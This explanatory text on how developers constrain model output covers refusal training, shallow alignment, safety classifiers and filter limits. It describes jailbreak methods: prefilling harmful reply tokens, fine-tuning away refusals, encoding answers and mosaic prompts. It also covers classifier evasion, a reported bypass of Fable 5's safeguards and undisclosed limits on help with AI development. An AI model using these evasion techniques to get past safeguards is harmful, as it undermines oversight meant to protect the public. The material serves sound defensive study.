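Deletion can't stop a model from using facts that a user supplies, so developers also constrain what the finished model writes. They usually train the model to refuse certain requests. Companies that keep their weights private can add classifiers that monitor each conversation and can cut it off.

### Teaching a model to refuse

A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives. If the text asks for help breaking into a house, the model may continue with a list of instructions. Developers use two kinds of fine-tuning to change this.

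In one method of refusal training, people write requests paired with good replies, including refusals of harmful requests, and training makes those replies more probable. In another, the model writes several replies to a request, and people or another model pick the best one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains a separate reward model to predict these choices, then adjusts the main model to write high-reward replies more often.

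Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. If p is a reply's current probability and p₀ is its probability before this stage, the loss for a pair is

−log σ(β × [log(p/p₀) for the refusal − log(p/p₀) for the harmful reply])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss falls as the refusal becomes more probable and the harmful reply less probable. A larger β makes the loss level off sooner, which keeps the model closer to its starting point.

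The loss depends only on the probability of each whole reply, so training can reduce it by changing only how the reply begins. Suppose a model opens its reply with "Sure" 80% of the time and then gives harmful instructions half the time, so the chance of harmful instructions is 40%. If training cuts the chance of "Sure" to 0.1%, the chance of harmful instructions falls to 0.05%, but the model still gives them half the time after "Sure".

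### A few words deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that refusal training tends to take a shortcut, mainly changing how a reply begins. They compared pretrained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, two open-weight models with about 7 billion weights each, with versions trained to refuse. On harmful replies, the two versions' predictions differed mostly in the first few tokens. The refusals were also formulaic. Llama began 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

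Starting a reply with a refusal can make even a plain pretrained model look safe. Plain Llama 2 gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". It had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who begin this way don't go on to help. Starting the reply with harmful text had the opposite effect on the version trained to refuse. It produced harmful text 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful reply, and 57.0% when given the first 40.

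Neither kind of training corrects this. People rarely write examples in which someone starts giving dangerous instructions and then refuses. Once a model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful reply for the reward model to penalize.

Such a small change is easy to undo. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the refusing Llama model on 100 harmful examples, and the share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps and 87.9% after six. A hundred examples can't teach a model much about 11 kinds of harm, so it must already have had most of the knowledge it needed.

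Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) had reached a similar conclusion in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using artificial tasks that made it easier to see what a model had learned. Fine-tuning typically added what they call a "wrapper" on top of the model's underlying abilities and rarely changed the abilities themselves. A few steps of training on a related task brought the old ability back. They warn that a developer could accidentally remove a safety wrapper while fine-tuning a model for something else.

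How often this happens seems to depend on the model. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to summarize conversations, its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. The same training barely affected Gemma, whose rate went from 1.8% to 2.0%.

#### Training deeper refusals

Ordinary training data contain no examples of a model stopping halfway, so Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples in which a harmful reply breaks off and becomes a refusal. Half the time, the refusal came after 1 to 100 tokens of harmful text. They mixed these examples with ordinary requests to keep Llama useful, then tested it against several kinds of attack.

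| Attack | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of the reply supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens of the reply supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Text added to the request by an automated search | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Unusual settings for choosing the next word | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's general usefulness hardly changed. In comparisons with an older model's answers, it won 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

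*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) extends refusals in another way, by organizing preference training into stages. Across three models, this suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard direct preference optimization. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of ordinary refusal training has usually faded, the suppression was still 2.7 times as strong.

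*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) instead uses information that the model already has. As a harmful reply gets longer, the model's internal activity differs more and more from its activity during a harmless one. The difference is hard to detect while the model is writing the next word, but it becomes much clearer if the developer inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn. A simple linear classifier can then detect the harm partway through the reply. Circuit breaking also works throughout a reply, by disrupting the model's internal activity.

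These methods mainly help against people who can only send prompts. Qi and colleagues' improved model still gave harmful replies after they fine-tuned it on harmful data, although often fewer than the original did. They also tried penalizing large changes to the first five tokens of the model's replies during fine-tuning. With this penalty, Llama gave harmful replies 4.6% of the time after training on the 100 harmful examples, instead of 88.9%. The penalty also reduced what the model gained from some harmless training. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems, it scored 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

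A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could impose this restriction. It doesn't protect an open-weight model, because an attacker who runs the training can leave out the penalty.

### Prejudice that preference training misses

Preference training can be shallow in another way. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) compared models' open statements about Black people with their reactions to African American Language. Using prompts that never mentioned race, they gave the models pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in that dialect and one in standard American English, and asked what the writer of each text was like.

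The models gave fairly positive descriptions of African Americans when asked directly about them. But the traits they associated with the dialect were more negative than any human stereotypes of African Americans that researchers had recorded. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical criminal trials, they were more likely to convict these speakers and sentence them to death.

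Training on human preferences made the models' open statements more favorable but didn't reduce the prejudice triggered by dialect, so the gap between the two measures widened. This is probably because people comparing replies can see an insult and mark it down, but a lower-status job suggestion looks unobjectionable unless they also see what the model suggested for someone who writes in another dialect. The constraints on lending and advertising avoid this problem because they apply to decisions measured across whole groups.

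In these artificial tests, a model judged someone from a short text. The newest model tested was GPT-4, and current models may behave differently. The direction of a bias can also change. The models in Karvonen and Marks's more recent résumé tests favored Black candidates, though they too responded to indirect signs of race. A developer therefore has to test a model's decisions on inputs that signal race indirectly, as well as its answers to questions about race.

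### How a safety classifier works

A safety classifier doesn't depend on the main model's willingness to refuse. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic builds one:

1. Write a policy, which they call a constitution. It lists restricted topics, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as high-school chemistry. Without the permitted list, the classifier would block too much.
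2. Have a language model without refusal training write requests on every topic, along with harmful and harmless replies.
3. Vary the examples by translating and rephrasing them and by adding known methods of attack. Have a model invent new attacks as well.
4. Add a large collection of ordinary, harmless conversations, to reduce false alarms.
5. Fine-tune one language model to screen requests and another to screen replies.
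6. Choose a threshold, the score above which the system blocks the conversation.

The second classifier scores a reply after each token, estimating whether the complete reply will be harmful. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system stops the reply. The user can therefore read the reply as the model writes it, without waiting for a final check.

The threshold is a compromise because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.38% of the rest blocks 95 harmful requests and about 3,800 harmless ones. If it wrongly flags only 0.05%, it still blocks about 500 harmless requests. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests.

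Artificial examples can also give a misleading impression of accuracy. With the US National Nuclear Security Administration, Anthropic built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. In a test on several hundred generated prompts, it caught 94.8% of the concerning ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. That is too few prompts to rule out a false alarm rate that would matter in practice. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations has a 13% chance of flagging none in a sample of 200. In real use, the classifier did raise false alarms, including on conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless.

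### What testing found

Sharma and colleagues mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, attacks that work on nearly every question in a field. They reason that a novice trying to make a weapon would need detailed, reliable help with many steps, so a jailbreak that works for only one question is much less dangerous.

Researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype model protected by a safety classifier, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One reported jailbreak seemed to have succeeded, but only because a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the reply.

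The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version blocked over 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of testing were on the stricter prototype, so they don't show how well the later version would resist determined people.

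*Constitutional Classifiers++*, the 2026 successor by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, reports that attackers had exploited weaknesses in the old design by scattering requests through longer harmless texts and by getting the model to disguise its answers. A classifier that read only the reply might miss a disguised answer, so the researchers built an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the request.

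This took 50% more compute to run, so they added a lightweight first stage that checks every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to the more compute-intensive classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a linear classifier that reads the main model's internal activity. The main model has already computed that activity, so the probe adds almost no computation. The researchers estimate that, for one open-weight model, a probe needs about 20,000 times less computation per token than a small separate classifier.

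During training, the probe's scores were averaged over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't trigger it. Training also gave most weight to the parts of a conversation where the score was highest, because a harmful conversation often starts harmlessly. The probe and the separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than using either alone.

People tested each design with eight questions about weapons. A "high-risk" vulnerability is an attack that got useful answers to more than five.

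| Design | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 28% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is the clearest result. In 2025, the older design added about 24% to the compute needed to run a model. If that figure still holds, the final design would add less than 1%. The rate of wrongful refusals is harder to compare. The researchers contrast the final design's 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073% of real queries, so most of the improvement didn't come from the new design. The 0.05% also includes any queries that the system was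 right to flag. The researchers measured it over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without letting the system block anything.

The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. In about 1,736 hours of testing the final design, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. At the older design's rate, they would have found about four high-risk vulnerabilities in the same number of attempts, and would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. Across the three newer designs, testers found 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the older rate, a difference less likely to be due to chance. However, the questions and rewards changed between some of the tests.

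*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* is more pessimistic, citing work that bypassed companies' classifiers with little effort. Cunningham and colleagues also acknowledge that experts outside their reward program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design, although this took considerable effort and automated tools. The classifiers make attacks slower and more difficult, which should stop most casual users but is less likely to stop a skilled group with plenty of time.

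### What no filter can do

Some researchers have tried to establish the limits of filtering mathematically. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, make several arguments that no filter can reliably judge what a text means:

- If a model can write computer programs, a filter that judges them by what they do runs into a classic result in computer science. No general procedure can determine, for every program, how it will behave.
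- If a model can follow instructions to encode its answers, a user can decode them later, while the filter sees meaningless text.
- If a user can split a forbidden task into harmless questions, each answer passes the filter and the user puts them together. The researchers call these "mosaic prompts".

The last argument is the hardest to answer with a better classifier, because each reply is harmless on its own. Bogen and colleagues make the related point that no technical method can control what people later do with a model's output. To block a mosaic, a developer has to track a user across many conversations or block the harmless pieces too.

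The argument about splitting up requests depends on the attacker knowing which pieces to ask for and how to assemble them, which may require much of the expertise they hoped to get from the model. The argument about encoding depends on the model working as well with encoded text as with plain text. Cunningham and colleagues found that two attacks that disguised requests and answers reduced Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. They caution that other attacks might reduce performance less, and more capable models may handle encoded text better.

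In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) consider filters that use less computation than the model they protect, as practical filters must. An attacker can hide a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has enough computing power to solve and the filter doesn't. Ball and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, attackers can easily construct harmful prompts for some models that no efficient filter can tell from harmless ones. They also describe a setting in which filtering the model's replies is computationally infeasible. They conclude that external filters can't make a model safe, and that the model itself needs good judgment.

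Their proof shows that such models and prompts exist. It doesn't show that every model is vulnerable in this way, that a real attacker would find the attack worth the trouble, or how often ordinary attacks succeed. A filter can be useful even if someone with enough time could get past it. The conclusion about outside filters applies less directly to a probe that reads the model's internal activity, because the model may have unpacked the request by then. This is a reason to prefer probes to filters that see only text, though it doesn't prove that probes are secure.

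### Changing the rules after release

Developers can change a classifier without retraining the main model, which is an advantage over deletion. Adjusting a threshold changes only one number and could take minutes. Changing what the classifier recognizes takes longer, as Anthropic found with its model Claude Fable 5.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government restricted access to it after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed its safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the bypass exposed no unusual ability. The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on July 1.

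The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic says its thresholds include a "safety margin", a range of requests that it blocks even though they are probably harmless. An attack that gets slightly past the threshold is therefore likely to reach only this range. The company made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

For biology, the margin at first covered almost everything. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company chose to release the model with a crude classifier rather than delay it for weeks or months. Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the policy to permit more harmless uses, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, the updated safeguards diverted about 85% fewer biology requests. The classifier still diverts requests about virology, toxicology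 and molecular design, so the model remains unsuitable for much professional research.

Quick changes are also easy to hide, because users can't easily tell a hidden restriction from a model that is bad at a task. Anthropic originally limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models and didn't tell users. It estimated that the limits affected about 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) reports that the company apologized after criticism and decided to make the limits visible.

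### Different rules for different users

A classifier can use context, which matters because the same sentence may be harmless in one conversation and alarming in another. But the conversation doesn't always show why someone is asking. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, so a vaccine researcher and someone building a weapon might ask the same questions. To treat them differently, the company has to know who is asking.

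*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's announcement of its November 9, 2026 release, describes the two as "the same underlying model". Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

When Fable's classifiers flag a request, the system usually passes it to a less capable model instead of refusing. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, most of the company's applications send flagged cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Claude Opus 5. Someone whose harmless biology question is flagged therefore still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. The safeguards need not reduce performance much on other tasks. On one test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%.

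Deletion could produce a similar pair of models, but only if the developer chose the boundary before training. With classifiers, Anthropic can approve a new laboratory, create an intermediate level of access or withdraw permission without changing the weights. However, approved users could still misuse the model or let someone else use their accounts. The monitoring also affects privacy. By default, Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days, although some business customers can avoid this.

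These safeguards depend on the company controlling the weights. Fable's weights contain everything that Mythos can do, and the two differ largely in the software that runs alongside the model. Someone who stole the weights could run them without that software, then fine-tune the model to remove any remaining refusals. If Anthropic had instead left the dangerous biology out of Fable's training text, the thief would still have to find that material and train the model on it.
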